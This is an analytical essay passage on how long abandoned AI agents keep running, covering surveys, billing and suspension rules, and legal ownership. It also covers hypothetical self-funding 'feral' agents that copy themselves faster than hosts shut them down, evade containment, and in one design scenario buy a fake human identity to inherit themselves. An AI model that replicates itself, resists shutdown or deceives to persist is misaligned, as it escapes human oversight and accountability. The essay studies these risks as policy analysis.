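### Agents that nobody knew about

The other much-quoted source, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), is an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals, conducted in January by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Only 21% said that their organisation had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that it fully retired them. While 68% claimed good visibility of their agents, 82% had come across at least one in the past year that they hadn't known about.

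The headline of the Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2026) used the last figure to claim that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments". The respondents had reported finding such agents, which were no longer unknown once found. The question was also broader than the headline. According to *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), it covered any agent or automated workflow that someone had created without telling the security, IT or governance team.

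Obsidian Security separates orphaned agents, whose builder has left, from unsanctioned ones, whose builder never asked for approval but may still work there and may well be attentive. The 82% figure mostly concerns unsanctioned agents. The figures on decommissioning are more relevant, but the lack of a formal process doesn't prove that agents survive, because plenty of people delete things informally.

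Token Security, which paid for the survey, has also published counts from its own customers. *The Agentic Pulse* reports that 65.4% of "agentic chatbots" had never been used since their creation, although they still had live access to company systems. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, the company's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, says that organisations treat agents like "disposable productivity experiments" and compares the result to the orphaned service accounts of older software. But the unused chatbots in Token Security's count have never done anything, because they act only when a person prompts them.

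Token Security also found that 68.6% of the agents at its customers were local agents, such as coding assistants, which run on an employee's computer and use that employee's credentials. When the employee leaves, the company normally takes back the laptop and closes the account, so the agent loses its machine and its access on the same day. These agents are therefore less likely to linger unnoticed.

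The agents most likely to outlast their builder are what Token Security calls production agents. They run on cloud servers, have their own credentials, and are triggered by a schedule or an incoming message. Among agents deployed with cloud providers, 81% ran on customer-managed frameworks, often as custom code on general-purpose machines. No platform dashboard lists such an agent, and to the cloud company it looks much like any other program.

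### What the sellers' figures can bear

Arrakis and Token Security both sell protection against the problem they measure. Token Security also helped write the survey's questions, and its essay on the results moves from the claim that "AI Agents Don't Retire. They Accumulate." to a description of its product. These commercial interests don't make the figures false. Arrakis's numbers are counts of recorded runs, which are harder to distort than opinions, and the alliance says its own analysts interpreted the survey.

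The companies' interest shows more in what they chose to count. A seller gains from a broad definition of dormancy and has no reason to report how many agents its customers had retired properly. The customers also aren't a random sample. A company may buy such a tool because its agents are out of control or because it is unusually careful, so it is hard to say whether the result is too high or too low. The "thousands of agents" may also come from a few large customers, which would be the same as the facility problem in the server studies.

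About 65% of respondents, or some 270 people, reported an incident involving an agent in the past year, and none of them said that it had no material effect on the business. This is odd enough to cast doubt on the survey's other results, because most kinds of security incident include some that do no real harm. The question may have made that answer hard to give, or respondents may have remembered only the serious cases.

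The server studies have a milder form of the same conflict of interest. Koomey and Taylor worked unpaid and without outside funding, but their data came from a company that sells tools for finding idle servers. Sellers have supplied most of the evidence on both subjects, probably because nobody else has access to data from so many companies. The figures are good evidence that dormant agents with live access are common among the sellers' customers, but they are a poor basis for estimating the percentage elsewhere.

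### A silent server and a working agent

The comparison with comatose servers has a flaw that better data would not fix. A server counts as comatose only if it shows no activity at all, so a server where an abandoned agent was still working should never have been counted as comatose, however long the agent's operator had been gone. Koomey and Taylor would have classed the machine as active if the agent had a 30-minute heartbeat, since it would register in about half of all 15-minute intervals, and as idle if the agent woke once a week.

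Comatose servers last because they have no users to complain and their cost is hidden in a larger bill, so nobody has a reason to look at them. A working agent, by contrast, sends messages, changes records and pays for model calls, any of which can attract attention. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from the security firm Mandiant in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop. It made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions. An agent that fails this way will not go unnoticed for long, whether or not it has an operator.

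Most agents are much less noticeable than that. Suppose a departed manager's agent compiles a sales summary every Monday and emails it to six colleagues, whose filters move it to a folder. At 50 cents a summary, the agent costs $26 a year and would take more than 1,900 years to spend what the accounting agent spent in an hour. Nobody complains, because the summary is harmless and might be useful to someone else. Such an agent could last as long as a comatose server while still acting every week. It is the strongest example for the view that abandoned agents linger unnoticed, but neither the server studies nor the counts of dormant agents would detect it.

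Nearly half of the workplace agents in Arrakis's sample had not run for six months but still had their permissions. Their inactivity fits better with the view that abandoned agents soon stop than with the view that they keep running. Many probably stopped because nothing triggered them any more, such as when a project ended, a form closed, or people stopped asking, rather than because a bill went unpaid or a credential expired. The remaining risk is that someone else will start them while they still have access.

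Measuring how long agents keep running after their builders leave would require the date each builder left and the dates of the agent's later runs. The essay on retiring agents proposes a similar check, which compares the date a company disabled an agent's identity with the date anything last acted under it. If the second date is later, the agent is still working. Companies have the departure dates in their personnel files and the run dates in their logs. Corbado, an authentication company, reports that Microsoft now gives administrators a list of agents without an owner, which may soon make some of the matching easier.

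## The case that agents with their own money could outlast everyone

The departed manager's weekly summary keeps running because his old employer pays for it, and it will stop when the employer cancels the account or goes out of business. An agent that covered its running costs from its own earnings would not depend on an operator's money, so the hazard from an operator's blocked card would disappear from the lifetime model. Its survival would then depend on whether it could keep finding customers and whether anyone would keep selling it computing power.

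The case that agents with their own money could outlast everyone rests mainly on two works from 2026. Hu and Fangting's is speculative design, in which designers make an object from an imagined future to show the problems it would cause. It is fiction built on some real technology, and it doesn't estimate how likely that future is. Qu and colleagues make the literal claim that self-supporting agents are a near-term possibility.

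### Feral agents

Hu and Fangting start from the fact that even the author of a program on a public blockchain can't withdraw it. In 2016, stopping one rogue program, The DAO, required a disputed change to the entire Ethereum network. An agent can also keep its keys in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that nobody can read, not even the person who deployed the agent. The agent might earn money by trading or selling analysis and spend it on model calls, computing and storage.

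Such an agent keeps running after its owner dies because no rule on the ledger distinguishes a dead owner from an inactive one. If its money runs out, anyone can refill its wallet and restart any program stored on the ledger. But the AI model runs on somebody's computers elsewhere, so a payment decades later would refill the wallet without reviving the agent if the host had deleted its memory for non-payment or nobody offered the model any more.

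Hu and Fangting call an agent without an owner "feral". Like a domestic animal gone wild, it keeps the abilities it gained under human care, but nobody is responsible for what it does. They note that feral animals adapt to new conditions rather than turning back into their wild ancestors, and that they do harm by thriving. Free-ranging cats, for example, kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States. By this analogy, the feral agents to worry about are those that work well, unlike the accounting agent that was noticed within an hour because it got stuck in a loop.

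An attentive owner notices when an agent strays from its purpose and corrects it. Once the corrections end, Hu and Fangting expect the agent to drift. Its model gets replaced, its memory fills up with whatever people and other agents tell it, and its changes to its own code accumulate. Market competition also eliminates behaviour that doesn't earn money. They write that "what survives is whatever sustains the metabolism", meaning the agent's income and spending.

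This argument applies only if markets have different versions of an agent to select among, either many differing copies or the successive versions of an agent that rewrites itself. A single agent that runs the same program with the same instructions for years will either cover its costs or fail to. Its behaviour could still drift because of its memory or a change of model, but there is less reason to expect that drift to make it more profitable.

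### An inheritance rule and how to defeat it

Hu and Fangting's imagined remedy is ERC-42424, a draft Ethereum standard dated 2035, which they published on a replica of the official website for such proposals. It requires every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody does, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common pool.

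The designers then attack their own design with the help of language models. In one attack, thieves bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take her agents. In another, people suppress the report of a real death so that the agents keep earning for whoever now holds the keys. Worst of all, a rule that transfers a valuable agent when a particular person dies gives somebody a reason to kill that person. The designers respond by adding more witnesses, waiting periods and a chance for the supposedly dead owner to object. Each fix brings back an institution that the blockchain was supposed to make unnecessary. In the final attack, an agent buys identity credentials, hires people to pass biometric checks on its behalf, and uses the resulting fake human identity to inherit itself.

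An agent that merely keeps trading after its owner's death doesn't need such a scheme. The standard would miss it anyway because, as Hu and Fangting acknowledge, adoption is voluntary. Someone who made no plans for their agents probably didn't name an heir either. ERC-7878, a real proposal from 2025 that lets owners of blockchain tokens leave them in a will, has the same limit.

### Four levels of independence

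Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as one that can get the resources it needs and keep operating without ongoing human involvement. They describe four levels leading to this. At level 1, an operator supplies the accounts and the money, as in the bicycle shop. A level 2 agent controls its own funds and covers its costs, but it runs on one machine, and the host can stop it by shutting that machine down, however much money it has. A level 3 agent rents other machines and copies itself to them. A level 4 agent also revises its own strategies and code, tests the changes and reverses those that fail, so it can cope when a market dries up or a platform changes its rules.

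A self-funding agent is at level 2 or above, but level 2 solves only the problem of unpaid bills. To outlast everyone, an agent would also need to survive the loss of any one host, which takes level 3, and decades of changes to the services it uses, which probably takes level 4. Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet.

For level 3, they give the condition λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that new copies must start faster than existing ones are shut down. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee survival, because in the standard model of a population with independent births and deaths, a line that starts with one member dies out with a probability equal to the death rate divided by the birth rate. If each copy starts three more a year on average, and hosts shut down each copy at a rate of two a year, a single agent's line has a two-in-three chance of eventually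 dying out. With ten copies running, the chance is below 2%, so a lineage is most fragile at the beginning. Even a large lineage is safe only if the shutdowns are independent, and Twitter's suspensions in 2023 showed that one company's decision can stop thousands of bots at once.

### What it takes to break even

An agent funds itself, according to Qu and colleagues, when

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

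E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week. The right-hand side adds up the five running costs over the same period, from model calls (C_inf) to failures and retries (C_retry).

Their paper cites enough figures for a rough example. One is from a LinkedIn post whose author says that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. Another, published in early 2026 by the maker of MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model, puts the cost of running it at about $1 an hour. If the agent ran on that model without a break, a week of use would cost $168. A server like the bicycle shop's would add about $4. The agent would have about $28 left before paying for tools and transaction fees, and failed attempts would use that up if they added one-sixth to the model bill.

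But the agent may not have needed the model all week. At one minute per post, 2,000 posts take about 33 hours and cost $33, which leaves more than $160. The result depends far more on how long the model runs than on the price of the server.

The size of the surplus also limits how fast an agent can copy itself. Suppose a new copy needs a week's costs, or $172, to start. An agent that saves $28 a week can afford one copy about every six weeks. It would meet the condition for level 3 only if copies ran longer than that, on average, before hosts shut them down.

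An agent whose income only matches its costs on average will eventually have a run of bad weeks that empties its wallet. If it has an average weekly surplus m, a standard deviation s and savings x, the chance that it ever runs out is approximately e^(−2mx/s²). With a surplus of $28 and a standard deviation of $100 (an invented figure), an agent with $200 saved has about a 33% chance of running out. With $1,000 saved, the chance is 0.4%. Each good year makes failure less likely, so a few agents could reach a hazard rate close to zero. But the formula assumes that the market never changes, which is its least plausible assumption over decades.

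Some agents would also have trouble saving. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer arrangements that pay them, such as a wallet they share with the agent or a rule that sends them part of any surplus above a threshold. Under such a rule, an agent whose developer had died would keep sending money to a wallet nobody opens, so its own savings would grow more slowly.

### Thin earnings

If one agent can earn money doing something, another agent probably can too. If a second blogging agent split the same $200 with the first, each would earn $100 against costs of up to $172. An agent's own copies would compete with it in the same way.

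Payments to automated services are small. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 30 days of payments through x402, a system that lets programs pay each other for things like a single data request. On Base, one of the blockchains x402 runs on, they counted 11.64 million payments worth $639,049 in total, or about 5 cents each. There were 84,314 sellers, five for every buyer, and the average seller took in $7.58. If model use cost $1 an hour, that would pay for 15 minutes a day and leave almost nothing for a server. At that rate, the sellers' combined revenue would keep about 890 agents running around the clock.

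Many of the sellers may be ordinary companies, and the average doesn't show how much the best of them earned. The count also covers only one currency on one network. An agent could earn much more elsewhere, for example by freelancing. On freelancing, Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, in which even a leading agent, Manus, completed only 2.5%. That result dates from 2025 and is weak evidence about current models. Qu and colleagues also note that hardly any tests measure an agent's revenue and costs together, so even a high score would not show that the work covered its costs.

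They reply that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow field, or only some of the time, and that running costs are falling. But falling costs also help the agent's competitors, so its prices would probably fall too. A better reply is that an abandoned agent has no owner to pay. A living owner closes a business that makes $1 a month because it isn't worth the trouble, but an abandoned agent can keep running it. Law professor Frank Fagan points out that the agent may also escape tax. If the tax authority can't find an owner, the agent can undercut competitors who pay tax. An abandoned agent could therefore survive on margins too thin for other sellers, at least until it needs an improvement that it can't make itself.

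### Agents that had to earn

The best-known attempt to make agents live on their earnings is Spore.fun, which began in 2024. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) credits it to Marvin Tong of Phala, a network that rents out sealed computing, and describes its rules. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token. When the token's valuation reaches $500,000, the agent can produce two offspring, and the token's holders vote on their traits. Phala, which hosts the agents, says that those that fail destroy themselves.

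*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) treats the agents as an experiment in evolution. Earlier digital evolution experiments ran in closed simulations and usually stopped producing anything new after an initial burst, whereas Spore.fun's agents dealt with real markets and people. Hu later reported with Fangting that some agents survived, others went extinct, and some exploited quirks of the platform. Their descendants also began to behave differently from one another, and exposure to social media was enough to make their ideologies diverge. This is the main evidence for the drift that Hu and Fangting expect, although these agents had human audiences throughout.

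A $500,000 valuation is the latest token price multiplied by all the tokens that will ever exist, so one person who pays $5 for a thousandth of 1% of them is enough to produce it. The agent can pay for computing only with its income from tokens that people buy, which may be far less than the valuation. In practice, these agents depended on speculation, and speculation requires attention. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) lists online attention among the forces that decided which of them survived. Unlike the forgotten weekly summary, an agent that funds itself by selling tokens can't be forgotten by everyone, because it needs buyers to cover its costs.

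Qu and colleagues describe most existing agents with their own wallets as similarly fragile because they depend on one source of income, usually joke cryptocurrencies, and a platform can end that income by changing its policy. Their other examples include Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a wallet. The BBC called it a crypto millionaire in a 2025 headline. Truth Terminal shows that an agent can attract a lot of money, but one success is weak evidence of a steady income.

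*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a program that its makers intended to exist for its own sake, not as a tool. They ran it in 2022 on an Ethereum test network, where money has no real value, and reported that it worked well. The trial showed that the program could copy itself, but not that anyone would pay real money for what it did.

### What the agent registry counts

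The nearest thing to a count of self-funding agents is a registry that follows ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard, and opened in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent there and link it to a file that describes what it does and where to reach it. By August, Jin and colleagues had found 386,665 registered identities on 26 blockchains.

Most of these registrations are not working agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration on three blockchains up to 13 May.

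| Blockchain | Registered agents | No link to a file | Valid file and a declared service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 53% | 3% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 9% | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 37% | 15% |

The last column comes to roughly 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total. Xiong and colleagues describe these agents' services as live in their abstract, but their classification required only that an agent's file declare a service. The share whose services answered could be lower.

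The empty entries look more like agents that never started than abandoned ones. Most agents that were registered without a link to a file and later got one did so within a day. On Ethereum, people registered nearly half of the agents in batches, and 1% of the wallets held 58.5% of them. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) examines the first 10,000, all of which joined within 7.7 hours. About ten weeks later, 7,856 of them had no link to a file, and only 72 had a description that Liu's software could retrieve and read.

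The registry's customer reviews are no better as evidence that an agent is still running. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as apparently coordinated fakes, and a false review costs a few cents at most. Jin and colleagues instead checked 605 wallets linked to registered agents that offered tools, and found that 445 had sent at least one payment or other transaction in the first seven months of 2026. A person can also send transactions from these wallets, so this doesn't show that an agent was running or earning money.

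The registry therefore shows that the number of registrations is a bad estimate of how many agents support themselves, but it can't show the true number. The estimate will probably get worse, because an entry stays on the blockchain after its agent has stopped.

### Who could still refuse to serve them

Qu and colleagues' argument relies on cryptocurrency because an agent has no legal identity and so cannot open a bank account. Some services already accept cryptocurrency for model access and computing. Qu and colleagues argue that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the blockchain level, and that an agent can spread its copies across several countries and providers. Companies and governments could then affect the "prevalence, not existence" of such agents.

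Even if nobody can control an agent's wallet, the company that issues its currency can often freeze the money in it. The x402 payments that Jin and colleagues measured were in USDC, a stablecoin (a token that a company issues and keeps at the value of a dollar). Hu and Fangting list freezes by stablecoin issuers among the ways to contain a feral agent, along with websites that stop listing it and data services that refuse its requests. An agent could instead hold a currency without an issuer, but the value of its savings would then rise and fall with the market, making it more likely to run out of money.

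Before anyone can refuse to serve an agent, somebody has to identify it. A host has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time and causes no complaints, so refusal seriously threatens an agent that spams people but is unlikely to stop one that quietly sells weather data. The third view also doesn't require many agents to escape. Qu and colleagues point out that early botnets were rare too, and a few agents that are hard to shut down could matter out of proportion to their number.

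### Who owns an ownerless agent

The law could shorten the life of such agents by giving someone a reason to take charge of them. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, considers a company, Parent, Inc., whose AI tool looks for gaps between existing patents. The tool's only general instruction is to generate profit. Without telling anyone, it sets up a business called Orphan, Inc. and sells medical software based on discoveries it never passed on. Fagan argues that Orphan, Inc. should belong to Parent under the doctrine of accession, under which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. He disagrees with the economist Tyler Cowen, who had suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent creates unprompted. Parent could also be liable for harm that Orphan, Inc. does, even if Parent could not have foreseen it.

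If nobody can trace the agent to a creator, Fagan would usually apply the rule for wild animals, which makes the first person to capture one its owner. An agent on a firm's private server would go to that firm. An agent on a rented cloud server would go to whoever first gained decrypted access, because the cloud company did nothing to attract it and has no special reason to look after it. If capturing an agent costs more than it is worth, or the agent is doing harm, governments or charities could offer a bounty. Hacking laws would have to change to allow these captures.

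These rules fit some abandoned agents better than others. The bicycle shop's agent is easy to trace because every account is in the dead woman's name, so it has a legal owner but no one to act. Hu and Fangting describe agents whose keys are stored in hardware built so that no one can extract them. A rule that rewards the first person to gain decrypted access won't work for those agents.

Fagan also discusses whether an agent could have a company but no owner. Shawn Bayern, another law professor, proposed a way to do this in 2014. A person forms a limited liability company, signs an operating agreement that binds the company to follow a piece of software's decisions, and then withdraws, leaving it with no members. Under the model law that many American states follow, such a company dissolves after 90 days without members. Fagan reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change,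 though he calls the company's status after 90 days uncertain. New York's statute allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement sets. Such a company could give an agent the legal name that its wallet lacks and let it sign contracts with hosts that don't take cryptocurrency.

Qu and colleagues see some use in limited legal status, because a court could then fine the agent, freeze its funds or require it to carry insurance. They would also hold liable the people who deployed it or profited from it, so that nobody could use the agent to avoid responsibility. Fagan doubts that legal status would help, since an agent could hide its income in untraceable copies just as a human owner could. He would prefer a human owner who can pay the taxes and damages. If a harmful agent runs on a private server, the server's owner can also stop it by turning off the power, even if its data are encrypted.

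## Does the bill keep getting paid? Automatic renewal and unpaid cloud accounts

Few agents earn their own money, so nearly all run on somebody's payment card or bank account. Most of these payments renew automatically, so the company keeps charging until the customer cancels. Hetzner's *Overview* (2025) states that most of the German server company's products keep running until the customer cancels them.

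When an operator dies or loses interest, the person most likely to cancel the agent's payments is gone. How long the agent keeps running depends on whether a payment fails and how quickly the host responds if one does.

### Payments without a payer

Server rent is usually a plain monthly charge. Access to AI models is often sold as prepaid credit, which can also renew automatically. Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues* gives the example of an account set to buy $100 of credit whenever the balance falls below $30. OpenAI and Anthropic have also sold prepaid credit with an optional automatic top-up. If the top-up is off, the agent's calls to the model fail once the credit runs out, so an agent that uses €10 a month and has €50 left will stop in five months.

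Cards expire every few years, which used to interrupt a lot of recurring payments. The card networks now run services to prevent this. A bank sends a customer's new card number or expiry date to Visa, and merchants ask Visa for the latest details before they charge the card. Mastercard's *FAQ & Support* describes an equivalent service for merchants that register. Dollar Bank's *Mastercard Automatic Billing Updater (ABU)* says that Mastercard requires the service for all consumer and business cards, so banks have little choice about taking part.

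These services are more likely to keep an agent paid for when its operator has forgotten it than when its operator has died. According to BECU's *Visa® Account Updater*, this American credit union passes on a new expiry date only after the customer activates the new card. Visa also tries to catch dates that banks failed to report by looking for purchases made in person with the card's chip, according to its *VAU Issuer Services*. Either way, someone must have the new card in hand. An operator who has forgotten about an agent will activate the card for everyday purchases, which may keep the agent running for several more years. If the operator has died, a relative would have to activate or use the card.

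When a bank learns that a customer has died, it normally blocks the accounts in that person's sole name and cancels the cards. The updating service can then tell merchants that the card is closed. Visa passes on only new numbers, new dates, closures and advice to contact the cardholder, so the host of the bicycle shop's agent would learn that its customer's card no longer worked, but not that she had died. If nobody informs the bank, it has no reason to stop the payments. A joint account usually stays open for the other holder, who may go on paying for an agent they have never heard of.

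### Replaced cards as a test of attention

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) measures how long living people keep paying for subscriptions they no longer want. It uses 2017 to 2021 records from a large American card network to follow about 635,000 subscriptions to ten big services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. In each case, the bank had replaced the subscriber's card 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up.

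A subscription normally renews if the customer does nothing. After the customer's card is replaced, however, the subscription usually ends unless they enter the new card details. If subscribers reviewed their subscriptions every month and could cancel without effort, few would leave just because their card had changed.

The services lost an average of about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% in each of the two months around a card replacement. One service had lost almost no one before the replacement and then lost more than 30% of its subscribers. Spending on groceries and petrol returned fully to its earlier level, so people don't seem to have stopped using the account, which makes it less likely that they moved their subscriptions to another card.

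Einav and colleagues then fitted a model in which a subscriber looks at the subscription in any given month with probability λ, and cancels if it is worth less to them than its price. The average λ across the ten services was 0.18, with a range of 0.045 to 0.50. Inattention raised sellers' revenue by an average of 87% over what it would have been if subscribers had looked every month. The increase ranged from 14% to 230%, with the highest figure for a service whose subscribers stayed for an average of 14.2 months instead of 3.9.

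A second model, in which people pay attention but find cancelling a chore, fitted the data about as well and gave an average increase in revenue of 120%. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the stronger force, although they call their evidence circumstantial. In *Discussion*, his comments on the paper, Strulov-Shlain argues that the right remedy depends on why customers don't cancel. The same is true of abandoned agents. A reminder from the host would get an agent cancelled if its operator had forgotten it, but might not if the operator kept putting off the cancellation.

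In the lifetime model, λ can represent the monthly chance that an operator who has lost interest notices the bill. The average wait before they notice is 1/λ months, which is 2 months for the service with the most attentive subscribers and 22 months for the service with the least attentive. The average across the ten services is between eight and nine months. If the operator has died, λ is zero, and only someone else can notice the bill.

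These rates are a rough guide at best. Einav and colleagues excluded business cards and kept only accounts with some spending in every one of 25 months, which must have removed nearly all cardholders who had died. Subscribers to a newspaper or streaming service also get reminders that it exists, whereas people who rent a server may get only an emailed invoice. Operators of agents could therefore take longer to notice that they are still paying, though people who rent servers may read their bills more carefully than newspaper subscribers do.

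The study cites a consumer survey in which nearly 90% of respondents underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions, but it doesn't compare cheap subscriptions with expensive ones. Small, steady charges are probably the least likely to be noticed, because a €15 charge that matches last month's gives nobody a reason to question it. An agent that is working normally produces this kind of charge.

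One remedy would be to require customers to confirm their subscriptions at intervals. In the inattention model, a confirmation every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue. The same rule for rented servers would stop most unattended agents within six months, except those that can read the confirmation email and click the button.

### When the payment fails

A declined card doesn't necessarily stop payment. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, may charge any other valid payment method on the account. DigitalOcean, a cheaper host, may do the same, according to its *Late Payments* page, and Google lets customers add a backup card. A second card helps an abandoned agent only if it still works after the first one fails. If both cards were from the same bank and belonged to the same person, who has since died, they will probably stop working on the same day.

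If no card works, the host starts enforcing the debt. The table compares the rules of three large cloud companies with those of two cheaper hosts. The rules come from AWS's agreement and help pages, Microsoft's *Azure subscription states* and *Resolve past due balance for your pay-as-you-go Azure subscription*, Google's billing guidance, Hetzner's *Payment Overview* (2025) and DigitalOcean's page.

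| Host | Notice | Suspension | Machines | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Given when it suspends | Possible as soon as a payment is overdue; account closes 30 days later | Customer loses access | Deletion after the closure becomes permanent, 60 days on |
| Microsoft Azure | Warning in the customer's online account | No fixed day | Shut down; storage becomes read-only | Deletion 90 days after service ends |
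| Google Cloud | No fixed period; service may slow down first | No fixed day | All services stop, sometimes after a lag | Possible deletion after "a protracted period" |
| Hetzner | Reminder after 10 days, then warnings | Case by case, sooner for new customers | Locked | No guarantee that they survive |
| DigitalOcean | Email when the account becomes past due | No fixed day | Keep running while past due, then power down | Possible deletion, no fixed day |

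None of the five commits to a number of days between a failed charge and the shutdown of a machine. DigitalOcean used to promise deletion after 14 days of suspension, but its current rules have no timetable. Some smaller companies do set specific deadlines. VPSDime's *When invoices are due, and what happens if you don't pay* sets suspension at 3 days overdue and deletion at 10. Under the storage company Wasabi's *Pay-Go Delinquency Timing*, the account works normally for 30 days and accepts no uploads for the next 30, and the customer loses access on day 61.

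Customer reports suggest that Google's timing varies too. In the forum post *Billing Account Suspended*, a customer with an expired card and a debt of $403.81 reports being given three business days before deletion. Another thread, *My VM was deleted by system due to delay payment about 30days*, is about a machine that was deleted after about a month. One contributor to that thread had been suspended several times over the years, when a payment was declined and the backup card had expired. Each time he read the notices, paid and got everything back. An abandoned agent's operator won't do that. If the host's reminders go to the bicycle shop's mailbox, the agent may be the only one reading them, and it has no new card to provide.

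Suspending an unpaid account may stop an agent only temporarily. According to a reply on AWS's forum, *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, the company blocks access to a suspended customer's machines but doesn't immediately delete them. If someone then pays by card, AWS restores service automatically, normally within minutes. Hetzner also reactivates an account once the money arrives, unless it has already given notice of termination. On DigitalOcean, somebody has to turn the machines back on manually.

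To close a dead customer's Hetzner account, the heirs list the services, ask for termination and pay any outstanding invoices, by bank transfer if they can't log in. Termination takes at least 30 days. An heir who pays an overdue invoice without asking for termination could switch the agent's server back on, and if the timer starts with the server, the agent would go back to answering customers. An heir who ignores the invoice may hear from a debt collector, which gives somebody another chance to learn that the server exists.

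A Google Cloud project is the container for a customer's machines and data. Google calls a project orphaned if, for example, the Google accounts of all its owners no longer exist. It marks orphaned projects for deletion immediately and deletes them about 30 days later, but it exempts any project that is linked to a billing account or shows recent activity in its logs. If an agent is still working and its bill is being paid, its project is exempt on both grounds.

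### Two timelines

Suppose the bicycle seller dies on 10 March 2027 and her only card expires on 31 May. Nobody activates the new one. Her server costs €15 a month, and her host follows VPSDime's timetable. The agent uses €10 of model credit a month, and an automatic top-up adds €20 whenever the balance falls to €5, most recently on 20 May. The other dates and the one-month grace period for the two yearly bills are invented.

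| Bill | First failed charge | How long the service continues | Service ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server, monthly | 5 June 2027 | 3 days | 8 June 2027 |
| Model credit, topped up as needed | 20 July 2027 | 15 days, on the last €5 | 4 August 2027 |
| Mailbox, yearly | 14 November 2027 | 30 days | 14 December 2027 |
| Domain name, yearly | 10 January 2028 | 30 days | 9 February 2028 |

The agent stops on 8 June, 90 days after its operator's death. Every payment went through for the first 87 days. The server fails first because it is billed often and its host cuts off service soon after a missed payment. If a card stops working at a random moment, the next monthly charge is on average two weeks away, and the next yearly charge six months. A host that waited as long as Wasabi does would cut off the server on 5 August, one day after the model credit ran out.

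The order can also change when one company sells several of the services. If the agent used Google for both its server and its model, an unpaid server bill would stop the model too. When Google Cloud suspends a billing account, it also suspends prepaid use of its Gemini models, even if credit remains.

In the second timeline, she dies on the same day, but she had paid for the server by direct debit, which Hetzner accepts from euro accounts. The payments come straight from her bank account, so there is no card to expire, and nobody tells the bank that she has died. The account holds €3,600 and the agent's bills come to €30 a month, so the balance could cover them for ten years, until March 2037.

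The model credit is still bought with a card, however, and this one expires on 31 August 2029. The next top-up fails, and the credit runs out by the end of November at the latest. The agent then stops working, more than two and a half years after its operator died. The server keeps renewing, and every fifteen minutes the program still collects the email, calls the model and gets an error.

Few dead people's agents will get that far, since relatives usually have to contact the bank to settle the estate. The second timeline is more realistic for an operator who is alive but has lost interest. They activate each new card and their salary refills the account, so billing never forces the agent to stop. Failed payments end agents quickly, mostly after somebody reports a death or nobody renews a card, but probably more agents belong to operators who can pay and aren't looking.

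### Paid accounts that nobody logs in to

Hosts could find out how large that group is by counting accounts that have paid products but no login for a year. Hetzner already tracks logins, because it closes accounts that have had none for a year and have no active products. The count would be more informative if hosts broke it down by monthly spending and reported how each account ended.

A simple count of accounts without logins would include many healthy ones, since companies often manage their servers through automated tools and don't need to log in. Failed payments offer a better test, much as replaced cards did for Einav and colleagues. A host could take every account that has had no login for a year, wait for its card to be declined, and record whether anyone responds. If the operator enters a new card within a week, the account wasn't abandoned. A lack of response is harder to interpret,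 because some customers who are still around are happy to let a service lapse. Einav and colleagues cite a 2022 study by the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, in which subscribers whose payment was rejected were 70% more likely to cancel. The test would also miss every account whose payments never fail, where an abandoned agent could last longest.

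## Can money set aside in advance keep software running?

An agent whose operator has paid in advance doesn't need a working payment card until the money runs out. If the price stays fixed and the balance earns no interest, an agent that costs $5 a day can run on $10,000 for 2,000 days, or about five and a half years.

### Buying a fixed term

The large cloud companies sell capacity in advance, usually for one or three years, at a discount. On AWS, a reservation covers the machine, but AWS still bills monthly for storage and data transfer. If the operator's card has stopped working, AWS could suspend the account over a few dollars of storage, even if the machine has two prepaid years left.

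A .com domain can be registered for ten years at most, so companies that sell longer terms are promising to keep renewing. In 2023, WordPress.com began selling 100 years of website hosting and a domain name for $38,000. The company or a successor will have to renew each customer's domain at least nine times. The price works out to $380 a year, which is ample for a small website but would run the $5-a-day agent for only 76 days a year.

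Credit for AI models is harder to stockpile, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both made prepaid credit expire a year after purchase. If the whole $10,000 were model credit, the agent would spend $1,825 of it and lose the other $8,175.

Prices can also rise before the balance runs out. On 1 April 2026, Hetzner raised the price of its small servers in Germany and Finland by about a third, for existing customers as well as new ones, according to Next's *Hetzner aussi augmente fortement le prix de ses VPS et serveurs dédiés*. A rise of that size shortens the time a balance lasts by about a quarter.

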